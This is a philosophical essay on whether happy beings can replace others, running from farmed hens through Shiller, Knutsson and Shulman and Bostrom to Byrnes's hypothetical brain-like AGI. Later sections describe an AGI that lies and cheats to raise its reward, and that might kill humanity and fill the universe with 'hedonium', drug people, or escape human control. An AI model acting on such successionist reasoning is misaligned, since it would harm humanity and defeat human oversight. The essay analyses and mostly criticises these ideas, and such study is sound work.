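Under Miguel's restriction, the consequences of a sequence of actions are not consequences of any single action in it. A utilitarian who accepts this could reject replacement without giving up the total view. Miguel thinks the restriction also answers the objection that utilitarians can never know whether they have acted rightly. If someone spares a pregnant woman and one of her descendants becomes a murderous dictator, the atrocities result from a sequence that includes the dictator's own actions, so they don't make it wrong to have spared her.

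Miguel considers a farmer who presses a single button that both kills one hen and causes a machine to raise another. He answers that someone first had to set up the machine, so the new hen's life still results from a sequence of actions. But someone also had to make the gun a farmer uses to shoot a hen, and by the same reasoning the hen's death would not be a consequence of the shooting. If we can ignore the gunmaker, it is hard to see why we can't also ignore whoever set up the machine.

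Miguel also considers the objection that we should judge the farmer's whole plan. Part of his reply is that people cannot choose sequences that include other people's actions. If so, only a farmer who kills and breeds her own hens could use this defense. But many farmers buy chicks from hatcheries by arrangement, and Miguel admits that he has no answer for cases where people coordinate.

### Regan's objection to receptacles

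Tom Regan had already offered the kind of alternative to utilitarianism that Pluhar called for. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that utilitarians treat individuals as mere receptacles for value, as if they cared whether the liquid in a cup was sweet or bitter but not about the cup itself. As Delon says, replaceability is a crucial ground for this objection.

Regan held that every "subject of a life" has equal inherent value, which is separate from the value of its experiences and does not depend on how happy or useful it is. Such a being has beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and some sense of its own future, and it acts to get what it wants. Its life goes well or badly for it, regardless of its usefulness to others. Regan argued that these beings have a right to respect, which we violate if we harm them merely to bring about a better overall result. He counted death as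 a harm, even to an animal that has no idea of death, because it takes away all further satisfactions. On his view, killing a subject of a life for others' benefit is therefore wrong even if the killing is painless and an equally happy being takes the victim's place.

Hens are less clearly subjects of a life. Regan was most confident about mentally normal mammals aged a year or more, and wanted us to give other animals the benefit of the doubt. So his theory also makes protection depend partly on memory and a sense of the future, and there is little evidence about these in hens. Sebo describes a less demanding approach by Christine Korsgaard. She argues that when we treat what matters to us as mattering absolutely, we commit ourselves to treating what matters to any other being, including animals that cannot reason, in the same way. On that basis, a hen could have rights simply because things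 matter to it.

Singer answers the receptacle objection by saying that replaceable beings still count, and that any sentient being's interests deserve equal consideration. A utilitarian like Singer cares how each hen feels, unlike the farmers who care about the number of eggs and, as United Poultry Concerns complains, speak of "replacement" hens as they might of spare parts.

A utilitarian can go further and regret the first hen's death for its own sake, even if the second hen's life makes up for the loss in the total. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may likewise regret the other's death without thinking she chose wrongly. This shows that utilitarians can care about individuals, but it doesn't remove Regan's objection. The doctor did not kill one patient to save the other, whereas the farmer kills one hen so that another can live, and regretting the death does not protect the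 hen that is killed. A better utilitarian reply is that Regan's idea of inherent value is obscure. It seems to explain why we may not trade one individual for another only because he defines it as something we may not trade.

### When rights conflict

Regan thought that if we cannot respect everyone's rights and the harms are comparable, we should harm the few rather than the many. But if one individual would suffer a much greater harm than any of the others, he thought we should protect that individual, however many others there are.

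He applied this second rule to a lifeboat carrying four people and a dog, which will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Regan said it should be the dog, because the dog would lose less by dying than any of the people would. He added that we should sacrifice even a million dogs to save the four. Many readers find this hard to reconcile with the claim that dogs and people have equal inherent value. Regan could answer that beings of equal value can lose different amounts by dying, and that everyone in the lifeboat is already in danger, whereas a farmer puts her hen in danger. That is a fair answer for farming, but it means the dog's equal value counts for very little when lives conflict.

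According to Sebo, Alasdair Cochrane takes a more flexible approach by distinguishing the rights animals have if other things are equal from those they have once we have considered everything. But to work out an animal's final rights we must again weigh interests, which makes it less clear how much protection a right adds. McMahan's constraints also allow such weighing, and are weaker for hens than for people.

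Suppose that the farmer's hen is a subject of a life with 40 units of pleasure ahead of it. The prior-existence view and Regan's theory both condemn killing and replacing it, but they disagree about other choices:

| The choice | Total view | Prior-existence view | Regan's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the hen for a gain of 5 and breed one with a life worth 40 | Permissible (+5) | Wrong (−35) | Wrong |
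| Kill the hen for a feast that gives 100 people 0.5 units each, and do not replace it | Permissible (+10) | Permissible (+10) | Wrong |
| Breed an incurably miserable hen (−100) for a gain of 5 | Wrong (−95) | Permissible (+5) | Uncertain |

The feast shows how little protection the prior-existence view gives the hen when many people want to eat it. On that view, creating a new hen can't make up for killing this one, but the guests' combined enjoyment can, even though none of them would lose much by eating something else. Regan's theory rules out both kinds of compensation, which is closer to what most people mean when they say an individual is irreplaceable.

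Breeding the miserable hen is a harder case for Regan, because the hen has no rights to violate before it exists. He could say that the breeder creates a hen with a claim not to suffer that nobody can satisfy, whereas a happy hen that never exists has no claim at all. He would then get the asymmetry without ranking outcomes, but he would have to say whether the farmer may hatch her 1,000 eggs when she knows that one of the hens will have such a claim.

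## The argument applied to humanity as a whole, 2017 to 2026

If a new hen can make up for the loss of an equally happy one, then happier beings might make up for the loss of humanity. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described the objection that a utilitarian cannot condemn painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Knutsson (2019) notes in *The world destruction argument* that academic writers barely mentioned this objection afterwards. The objection is harder to ignore if we may one day build artificial minds whose lives are much better than ours.

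### Shiller's peaceful extinction

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Shiller argues that we should bring about our own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can use the planet's resources. He does not propose killing anyone, and he rules out both force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. The argument runs as follows:

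1. We will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant features we choose, including consciousness and a capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if different people will exist as a result.
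4. Resources are finite, and artificial beings would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
5. Therefore, once we can design such beings, we should let humanity die out and devote our resources to them.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and argues for the third. Most people agree that we should not improve our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who will be born. He thinks it is hard to accept this and deny that we should make small sacrifices to give future generations much better lives. The distinction between causing a loss and withholding a benefit does not separate the two cases, because each policy would lead to the birth of different people, as in Singer's climate example, so no particular future person loses or gains from our choice. Shiller adds that almost any major policy will have both good and bad effects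 on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly do anything.

Shiller's position is easier to defend than that of the farmer who replaces her hen, for two reasons. Nobody dies early, so his proposal violates neither the rights Regan defends nor McMahan's constraint against killing. And if each couple has one artificial child instead of one human child, Shiller needs to assume only that creating a happier being is better than creating a less happy one. McMahan accepted that judgment and denied only that it could justify a killing.

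The third premise, however, requires that we would lose little, which is doubtful. Many people want children and grandchildren of their own. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres reports Samuel Scheffler's argument that many of us would become despondent, and detached from much of what we value, if we knew that humanity was about to end. Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company, and he compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own race or sex. But someone can long for a child without thinking that other beings matter less, and her disappointment is a real loss even if her longing has no deeper justification. Shiller also doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children, and if enough people go on having them, humanity will survive.

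Another objection is that our imperfections give our lives depth. He replies that we could design artificial beings with whatever imperfections are good for them, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. We might improve human beings instead, but he expects that building new minds will be easier than repairing ours, and improved humans would still need food and land. If diversity is valuable, artificial beings could differ from one another more than we do, and he allows that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. This concession weakens his conclusion, because if a small human community needs almost no resources, his argument supports a much smaller humanity but gives hardly any reason to end it altogether.

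Shiller says that readers may treat the argument as a *reductio*, a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The most reasonable one to reject is that we could know whether artificial minds feel anything. If they felt nothing, we would have exchanged Singer's Peopled Universe for the empty one. But Shiller points out that rejecting this assumption leaves the moral question open, because we may one day understand minds well enough to find out whether artificial ones feel anything.

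### Suboptimal Earth

In Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines. This would increase total future well-being, though possibly only slightly. In a variant, Suboptimal Paradise, the victims already live in a paradise without suffering. Traditional utilitarians, who hold the total view and give happiness and suffering equal weight, must judge the killing right in both cases.

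Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering, against its best-known objection. According to this objection, if only suffering counts, it would be right to kill everyone painlessly, because the dead do not suffer. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own similar view in 1955, and R. N. Smart presented it in English in 1958. Many philosophers have taken it as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson, who does not recommend killing anyone, replies that traditional utilitarians face an objection at least as strong.

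Suppose that sparing everyone leads to a future with 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. Killing everyone without replacing them leads to no happiness and no suffering, and killing and replacing them leads to a larger population with 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Traditional total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare everyone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone and replace nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
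| Kill everyone and create the larger population | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Traditional utilitarians must choose the last option, while negative utilitarians must choose the second and rank the last as worst of the three because it involves the most suffering. Each theory therefore requires killing everyone in some cases where the other forbids it.

Knutsson finds the killings that traditional utilitarianism would justify harder to accept than those negative utilitarianism would. He says killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander, or a vet puts down an injured animal. Creating extra happiness does not seem a good enough reason for such a serious act. But the officer shoots an aggressor and the vet acts for the animal's own sake, so neither example resembles killing contented people to prevent a few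 mild headaches, which negative utilitarians would also have to approve of. The two theories seem about equally vulnerable to the objection, so it gives no reason to prefer the traditional theory. This is all Knutsson has to show, and someone who rejects both theories can agree with it.

He also denies that positive well-being exists. When he calls an afternoon at a spa pleasant, he means that it involves less discomfort than usual. If he is right, the hen's four remaining years contain no pleasure for it to lose, and a hedonist could no longer use the deprivation account to show that killing the hen harms it. Most people who have enjoyed a meal or music will think he has misdescribed their experience.

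### What utilitarians can say in reply

Utilitarians cite grief and fear as reasons against ordinary murders, but these reasons hardly apply to Suboptimal Earth. If the killing is instant and without warning, nobody fears it beforehand, and if everyone dies, nobody is left to grieve.

A better reply is that the killer might fail. Suppose sparing everyone leads to a total of *V*, successful replacement leads to *kV*, and a failed attempt leaves nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt has an expected total of *pkV*, which is higher than *V* only when *p* is greater than 1/*k*.

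| How much better the replacement would be (*k*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 1.001 times as good | More than 99.9 per cent |
| Twice as good | More than 50 per cent |
| 1,000 times as good | More than 0.1 per cent |

The risk of failure is a convincing reason not to kill everyone for a slight gain, the case Knutsson used against the theory, but a poor reason if the gain is large.

The calculation changes if the new beings can exist without anyone's death. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his book *Superintelligence* that it would be absurd to deny existing beings even one galaxy out of billions. If sparing humanity reduces the possible total by only a billionth, killing us would raise the expected total only if the chance of failure were below one in a billion, and nobody could reasonably be that confident.

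This is the best reply available to a pure utilitarian, but it depends on the risk that the killing would fail. For a utilitarian, the total matters even when the share is small. Torres cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. A billionth of that is 10⁴⁹ lives, compared with about eight billion people now alive. If the killer were certain to succeed, those extra lives would outweigh ours, just as enough new lives would outweigh one person on McMahan's account of interests without its constraints. The reply also assumes that people would not stop the new civilisation from developing. If they were likely to do so, sparing them could mean losing far more than one galaxy.

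Utilitarians also have reasons to cooperate. If they seemed willing to kill everyone, they would find few allies, so they do better to compromise with others and commit in advance to keeping their promises. But a dictator who controls the whole planet may not need allies. One could answer that even he should worry about powers beyond Earth, or about being in a simulation that someone is using to test him. Knutsson discusses a related argument, that the dictator's choice is evidence of how similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose, perhaps in ways he would hate. These considerations may lower the expected value of killing, but they are so speculative that a new discovery in physics could reverse the conclusion, and the wrongness of killing everyone should not depend on such a discovery.

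R. M. Hare recommended that we train ourselves to follow firm moral rules, since people who calculate case by case make mistakes. A good utilitarian would then be unable to bring himself to kill everyone. Knutsson answers that the act would still be right by utilitarianism's own standard, whatever habits the agent had. The best habits may also differ from person to person, and it could be best for a president to be ready to act when vast amounts of well-being are at stake. Hare's advice is a reason for people to have a strong aversion to mass killing, but it doesn't weaken the objection to the theory.

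Someone who is not sure that utilitarianism is true can add that it would be reckless to kill everyone because of one theory if there is a fair chance that people have a right not to be killed. This seems right, even when the killing is secret and the gain is large, provided we do not let the size of the utilitarian gain settle every question. But this argument does not defend utilitarianism, because it only restrains people who suspect that their theory is mistaken.

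The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. On this view, our horror at Suboptimal Earth reflects an aversion to killing that helped our ancestors survive, and we should not expect it to be a good guide to such a strange case. Defenders may add that personal identity does not matter, so it makes no difference whose experiences are good. Parfit's case of the divided brain gives them limited support, because the mind that survives in that case is closely connected to the patient's, whereas the new beings on Suboptimal Earth would remember nothing of our lives and carry on none of our intentions.

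Few philosophers have accepted the conclusion in print. Knutsson finds that Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, comes closest. Tännsjö hopes that wiser and happier beings will succeed us and imagines a night sky where every light is "a blissful robot". But he writes about us stepping down, and as far as Knutsson knows, he has never endorsed killing everyone.

### Minds that get more from less

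The gain in well-being from replacing us could be very large. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Robert Nozick described such a being in 1974, calling it a "utility monster", and objected that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The simplest is to need few resources to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. Digital minds could also have better experiences. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having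 any more offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Designers could make digital minds' pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

Other routes depend on what well-being is. A digital mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist, and a simple preference utilitarian would have to count its life as a success. On Singer's debit view, however, creating and satisfying that desire achieves nothing. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so speed mainly lets one individual fit thousands of years of experience into a single year. This matters to those who care more about benefiting existing beings than about creating new ones.

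*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, yet include the speed with which digital minds could multiply among the reasons to expect them. Rapid multiplication would increase the number of minds without making any one of them a super-beneficiary. The objection is correct, but it makes no difference on the total view, where a large population of modest beneficiaries can have as strong a claim to resources as one super-beneficiary. It matters more to someone who would let one person's great need outweigh another's small one but would not add up small benefits across many people.

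It is uncertain whether such beings will exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, Caviola and Saad asked how much of digital minds' welfare, ten years after the first one is created, would belong to individuals with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The reasons for doubt included the need for further breakthroughs and the lack of any commercial motive to build such individuals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility that digital minds will have strong desires but few conscious experiences. A hedonist would then have little reason to give them anything, while a preference utilitarian might have strong reason to do so.

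Shulman and Bostrom say that if super-beneficiaries come to exist, a simple utilitarian should transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. The prior-existence view helps avoid this outcome only before they exist, because it gives us no reason to create them for their own sake but counts their welfare as much as ours once they exist. Some have therefore argued that we should avoid creating them.

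Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise and compare three policies:

| Policy | Share for digital minds | Share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0 |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. They suggest that for ordinary humans C may be at least 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01 per cent of its wealth would be far more than we have today. They conclude that both sides should give up some chance of their favourite outcome to make C more likely. This is persuasive for people who are unsure which side is right or who will win, but a utilitarian with no such doubts would still choose B.

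One could try to justify a share for humans on the basis of welfare alone. According to a view called group prioritarianism, extra welfare matters less when it goes to a group that already has a great deal. Suppose that digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare as we do from the same resources, and that each group's contribution to the good is the square root of its total welfare. If humans get a share *x* of the resources, the value to maximise is

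√*x* + √(1,000(1 − *x*))

and it is greatest when *x* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If we use a logarithm instead of a square root, the best division is half and half. It is hard to see what could justify one function over the other when so much depends on it. The result also requires us to treat humanity as a single group. If every individual is a group of one, the theory favours replacing us again.

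Even a fair division might not last, because digital minds would soon outnumber us and, if they had votes, could change the rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the bargain. They compare protecting humans to protecting expensive minorities such as white rhinos and the British royal family. They recognise that designing someone's preferences so that she will consent to an arrangement may be objectionable. The same worry would apply to a farmer who bred hens that did not mind dying.

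The replaceability argument also applies to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. The new mind would be mature from the start and would exist only because the old one was deleted, so a computer with space for one mind is like a coop with space for one hen. If the minds were persons, each deletion could deprive a mind of a long future that it wanted.

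### Whether painless extinction would be bad

Torres asks why it would be bad if an artificial superintelligence killed everyone, and distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. People with further-loss views also count what would be missing afterwards. Parfit thought that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because only the death of everyone would end humanity's future. Pro-extinctionists hold that it would be better if humanity did not exist, although most of them condemn killing as a way to bring this about.

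Torres mostly holds an equivalence view, and notes that its verdict on instant, painless extinction may depend on whether Epicurus was right about death. Adding the possibility of replacement makes the disagreement sharper:

| View | Everyone dies instantly and nothing follows | Everyone dies instantly and happier digital minds follow |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view, if death harms its victims | Very bad | Just as bad |
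| Equivalence view, if Epicurus is right | Not bad | Not bad |
| Total view | Very bad | Better than sparing everyone, if the total is higher |

The first view is the only one on which the victims suffer a loss that the new minds fail to make up for. Other further losses, such as the unfinished scientific work, music, jokes and family celebrations that Torres mentions, are harder to classify. Digital successors might complete our physics, but it is less clear that their celebrations would continue ours.

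Different definitions of "humanity" can also obscure the disagreement. Torres quotes Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", and another by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that includes non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. On definitions like these, machines could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Two people who both say we must prevent extinction may therefore disagree about whether to prevent our replacement.

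### The quarrel over AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, turns the philosophical objection into a political warning that utilitarians have great influence in AI companies and that their beliefs endanger humanity. It argues that if AIs can feel, utilitarians must count their well-being impartially, and that if AIs also get more well-being from each unit of resources, total well-being will be highest when they have all the resources. The essay calls the belief that AIs should replace humans "successionism" and attributes it to some utilitarians and to "accelerationists", who want more intelligence in the universe whether or not it is happier.

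The essay's best argument is that a utilitarian might try to get round a public vote to keep AIs under human control, even without wanting humanity dead. Suppose the utilitarian believes that this policy would halve the welfare of the future, from 100 under an unrestricted AI civilisation to 50, and that removing the controls would carry a 10 per cent risk that AIs would wipe us out and then flourish. On the total view, the future is still worth about 100 if that happens, so the risk to humanity barely affects the sum. Reserving 0.01 per cent of resources for humans doesn't solve the problem, because there may be nobody who can guarantee the reserve.

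However, these figures overstate the AIs' case. Knutsson thinks it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach to artificial general intelligence would be best even for a traditional utilitarian, because a failure could prevent vast amounts of well-being or cause vast suffering. Machines that took over might feel nothing, or care nothing for one another's welfare. If there is a 60 per cent chance that an unrestricted AI civilisation would be worthless, its expected value is 40 and the utilitarian should vote for human control. Her support for humanity then depends on a guess about what machines feel, and better evidence could change it. The common utilitarian case for delaying AI to prevent extinction has the same weakness, since it assumes that all future value would be lost, which would not happen if happy AIs carried on after us.

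The evidence about what people in AI companies believe is much weaker than the argument. An essay in AI Frontiers claims that a large fraction of AI developers lean towards utilitarianism, but supports this mainly with personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. These ties do not show that anyone accepts the total view, let alone would risk human extinction for it. The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction.

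It also cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because AI will be fitter to survive. The essay reports no survey behind these numbers, so they are best read as one well-placed person's impression. The first group may also include people who aren't utilitarians, since someone might think AIs morally superior because they would be more honest or more just, rather than happier. Even if only 1 per cent of the people building powerful systems would welcome our extinction, that would be a reason for safeguards.

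Some of the quotations are stronger evidence, though mostly about accelerationists. The computer scientist Rich Sutton reportedly said that human extinction would be OK if we were really holding the universe back. By contrast, the utilitarian Matthew Adelstein wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he expects them to answer moral questions better than we do. Someone could agree that AIs should decide and still hope they would choose to preserve humanity.

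AI Frontiers proposes that the US government eventually block the influence of utilitarians in AI companies. Regulating what companies may do would be fairer and probably more effective. A law against releasing systems that could escape human control would apply equally to utilitarians, accelerationists and careless engineers, without requiring anyone to investigate employees' views on population ethics.

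The essay also recommends a theory called Eigenism, which weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. This explains why parents may put their own children first, but it does not clearly rule out replacement. Suppose that each human counts fully for us and each distant digital mind counts for only a millionth as much. Eight million billion digital minds with lives like ours would then count for as much as everyone now alive, and the universe might hold many more. If distant minds counted for nothing, we would have no reason not to torture them. Some digital minds would also be close to us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we may come to have closer ties to the AIs we work with than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

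## Whether an AGI moved by sympathy would accept replacing humans

An AI could come to favour replacing humanity even if none of its builders were utilitarians. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and brain algorithms at Astera, thinks an AI whose only social motive was sympathy for what others feel might kill everyone and fill the universe with pleasure.

### What a reward function does

Byrnes writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation work like those of the human brain. Such a system would learn by reinforcement, which means it acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more inclined to do whatever came before high rewards. The reward function is the code that sets this number. For a chess program, a programmer could write a reward function that gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and leave the program to learn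 which moves lead to wins.

On this account, people have a reward function too. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he says that the brain's reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and includes dozens of other drives. By "reward" he means a signal in the brain. Eating cheese causes rewards in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. Desires are learned. If we think of something just before a reward, that thing comes to seem good in itself. The brain unlearns the desire if it stops predicting reward.

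In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone who has built a brain-like AGI asks him what reward function to write. The AGI already lies and cheats whenever this raises its reward, and rival groups are at most a year or two behind. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, an AGI with sufficiently similar motives probably can too, so he takes human social drives as a starting point. He would not copy all of them, and would leave out traits such as bloodlust and teenage angst.

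### Sympathy Reward step by step

Byrnes calls the reward behind compassion Sympathy Reward. It arises roughly as follows:

1. The brain recognises that it is thinking about a person. Innate detectors respond to such things as faces, voices and ways of walking.
2. It forms an impression of how that person feels.
3. It classes the person as a friend or an enemy. If a friend seems to feel pleasure, the reward is positive, and if a friend seems to feel displeasure, it is negative. For an enemy the signs are reversed, and Byrnes calls the result Schadenfreude Reward.
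4. The more important the person seems, the larger the reward. The brain registers importance as a rise in bodily arousal.
5. Over time, the brain learns which thoughts and actions lead to these rewards, and a general desire develops for friends to be happy and not to suffer.

It hurts to hear that a friend is ill, even when the friend is far away. Byrnes compares this with the fear of spiders. We stay afraid when we close our eyes because the brain generalises from a spider we can see to one we believe is nearby.

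But the reward depends on how someone *seems* to be doing, so people can escape the penalty without helping. They can look away, persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, or come to see him as an enemy, as unimportant or as a kind of machine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things.

The theory is speculative. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet found the groups of neurons that would register friends and enemies. He also doubts that psychological experiments could establish his theory, because any result would be easy to explain. This is a serious weakness in an account of human beings, but it matters less for AGI, because programmers might write a reward function of this kind whether or not the brain has one.

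### From sympathy to bliss

In 2025, Byrnes claimed that Sympathy Reward gives people some motivation to do what a hedonistic utilitarian would recommend, even when most of us would object. For example, it inclines us to put unhappy people into machines that supply pleasant experiences, whether or not they agree, or to slip antidepressants into their drinks. He thinks it also played a part in lobotomies. Other motives usually prevail over this inclination.

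In 2026, Byrnes considered an AGI in which no other motive opposes sympathy. He thinks that, to a first approximation, Sympathy Reward would give it an impersonal desire for more pleasure and less displeasure. If it were powerful enough, it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or it might kill us all and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He can imagine worse futures, but he believes the vast majority of people would reject this one, as he does.

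He mentions the heroin and the killing one after the other, but the killing requires an extra assumption. An AGI that drugs us gives more pleasure to people it already cares about, but to kill us it must think either that our deaths are no loss or that someone else's pleasure can make up for them.

### Three ways to represent a painless death

Suppose the AGI considers killing a woman called Ana, instantly and in her sleep. It might represent her death in any of these ways:

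- Nobody suffers, so nothing is lost.
- Ana would have enjoyed more years, so pleasure is lost, but an equally happy successor would restore it.
- Ana herself is lost, and nobody else will do.

We can call these the no-loss view, the lost-pleasure view and the lost-individual view. On the no-loss view, the AGI agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies, so Ana's death would not harm her. On the lost-pleasure view, it reasons like a hedonist who holds the total view.

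A toy calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this. Each of 100 humans has 6 units of pleasure and 1 of displeasure a year, or +5 overall. The AGI could painlessly replace them with 100 successors who each have 9 units of pleasure and no displeasure. It could also drug the humans to raise each of them to +9. On the no-loss view, the AGI counts only displeasure. On the lost-individual view, it counts everything that the lost-pleasure view counts and subtracts 10 for each human who dies.

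| What the AGI does | No-loss view | Lost-pleasure view | Lost-individual view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the humans alone | −100 | 500 | 500 |
| Kills them and creates nobody | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Kills them and creates the successors | 0 | 900 | −100 |
| Drugs them | 0 | 900 | 900 |

On the no-loss view, the AGI reasons like a negative utilitarian and prefers killing everyone to leaving them alone, even if it creates no successors. On the lost-pleasure view, replacing people is as good as putting them on heroin drips, and better if their successors take less energy to run. On the lost-individual view, the AGI rejects replacement but still chooses the heroin drips, because it cares only about how individuals feel.

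The lost-individual view protects humans from replacement only if the number of successors is small enough, so McMahan's problem of numbers arises here too. If the AGI could create 1,000 successors instead of 100, replacement would be worth 9,000 − 1,000 = 8,000 on this view, far more than any alternative in the table.

### Which view sympathy would produce

A far-sighted AGI with Sympathy Reward should take the lost-pleasure view. The reward depends on how people seem to feel, and it responds to pleasure as well as displeasure. When the AGI compares possible futures, it will find that if Ana lives, her pleasure will bring it rewards that it would give up by killing her. Sympathy Reward can at first seem to produce the no-loss view because the dead do not seem to feel anything, so the AGI receives no penalty when it thinks about Ana after her death.

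This conclusion assumes that pleasure and displeasure count equally. Byrnes remarks that people should, in theory, go out of their way to see happiness in things around them so that they can share it, but he struggles to think of examples. Most of us do not even want to watch films whose characters are happy throughout. Suppose that other people's displeasure moves us ten times as much as their pleasure, and that programmers copy this into an AGI. Each human in the toy case is then worth 6 − 10 = −4, and the AGI would prefer a world without them. If the programmers corrected the imbalance, the AGI would take the lost-pleasure view and accept replacement.

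On Byrnes's theory, Sympathy Reward would not give an AGI a lasting commitment to the lost-individual view, because a desire for someone's happiness lasts only while it predicts reward. Each reward does come from a thought about someone in particular. If the AGI was thinking of Ana's smile just before a reward, it might learn to want *Ana* to be happy, and not just to want happiness. But once it learns that Ana brings it 5 and a successor would bring it 9, Sympathy Reward gives it no reason to stay loyal to her.

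Unlike sympathy, attachment is to a particular individual, whom no one else can replace. Parents who lose a child are not consoled by the thought that a new baby would smile as often. To build something similar, programmers would need a reward that depends on a particular individual's continued life and that no other individual could satisfy. Byrnes thinks that love and loneliness have their own brain circuits, but he basically sees no use for them in making AGI safe, because he thinks the engineering principles behind companionate love are not interestingly different from those behind the rewards he already describes. That may be true of the circuits, but the difference between love and sympathy still matters for whether an AGI would accept replacing humans.

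He is replying to people who say that AGI must love humanity, but such love would not help much either. It might be love for the species rather than for its members, like Leslie Stephen's concern for pigs, and the AGI could then replace every living person with a happier one. To protect Ana, the AGI would have to be attached to her as an individual.

Attachment also has drawbacks. People are attached to only a few others, and often favour them to the detriment of strangers. An AGI attached to Ana might sacrifice other people to save her, stop her from taking risks, or refuse to let her die when she wanted to. To protect everyone, it would also have to form billions of attachments, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

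### Whom the AGI would count

An AGI moved by sympathy will replace us only with beings whose pleasure it cares about. Byrnes worries that the AGI might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or that it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. If its sympathy depended on the same cues as ours, it might feel nothing for hedonium, which has no face or voice. But sympathies can change. Someone who thinks of bees as automatons may begin to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that all his friends now do. An AGI could come to care about faceless minds in the same way.

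Byrnes's gut feeling is that programmers should tune an AGI to care about people and not about animals. He expects it would still treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, and says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. That would give a farmed hen little protection. Caring only about people would stop the AGI from replacing us with hedonium, but it could still replace us with happier humans, who would also have faces and voices.

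The AGI might also care about some beings more than others. If each successor's pleasure counts for a fraction *w* of a human's, replacement in the toy case is worth more than leaving people alone only if 9*w* is greater than 5, or *w* is above about 0.56. One commenter on the 2026 post suggests that an AGI's concern might decrease with geographical or ideological distance. This would protect whoever is closest to the AGI, but the AGI might feel closer to successors it had designed than to humans.

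Another commenter doubts that compassion adds up across individuals at all. When a disaster has many victims, people often go numb unless one victim becomes vivid to them. If an AGI were like this, it would respond to whoever it was thinking about, and the totals in the table would not describe it. A single successor at +9 could then move it more than 100 humans at +5 would. Byrnes replies that a news report about distant victims is several steps removed from the situations that trigger the reward directly, unlike a room full of people looking at you. That explains why people go numb, but it leaves open how an AGI would add up the feelings of billions of people it never meets.

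### Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks that people rarely take the more extreme actions sympathy would lead them to because of a second drive, Approval Reward. We feel good when people we like or admire seem to think well of us or of what we are doing, and bad when they seem to think badly of us. According to *Social drives 2*, this is why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they look up to. Imagined approval can also feel good. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may turn their attention to how others see them 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. The pleasure of doing this is sometimes what we call pride, and it can lead people to be honest when nobody is watching.

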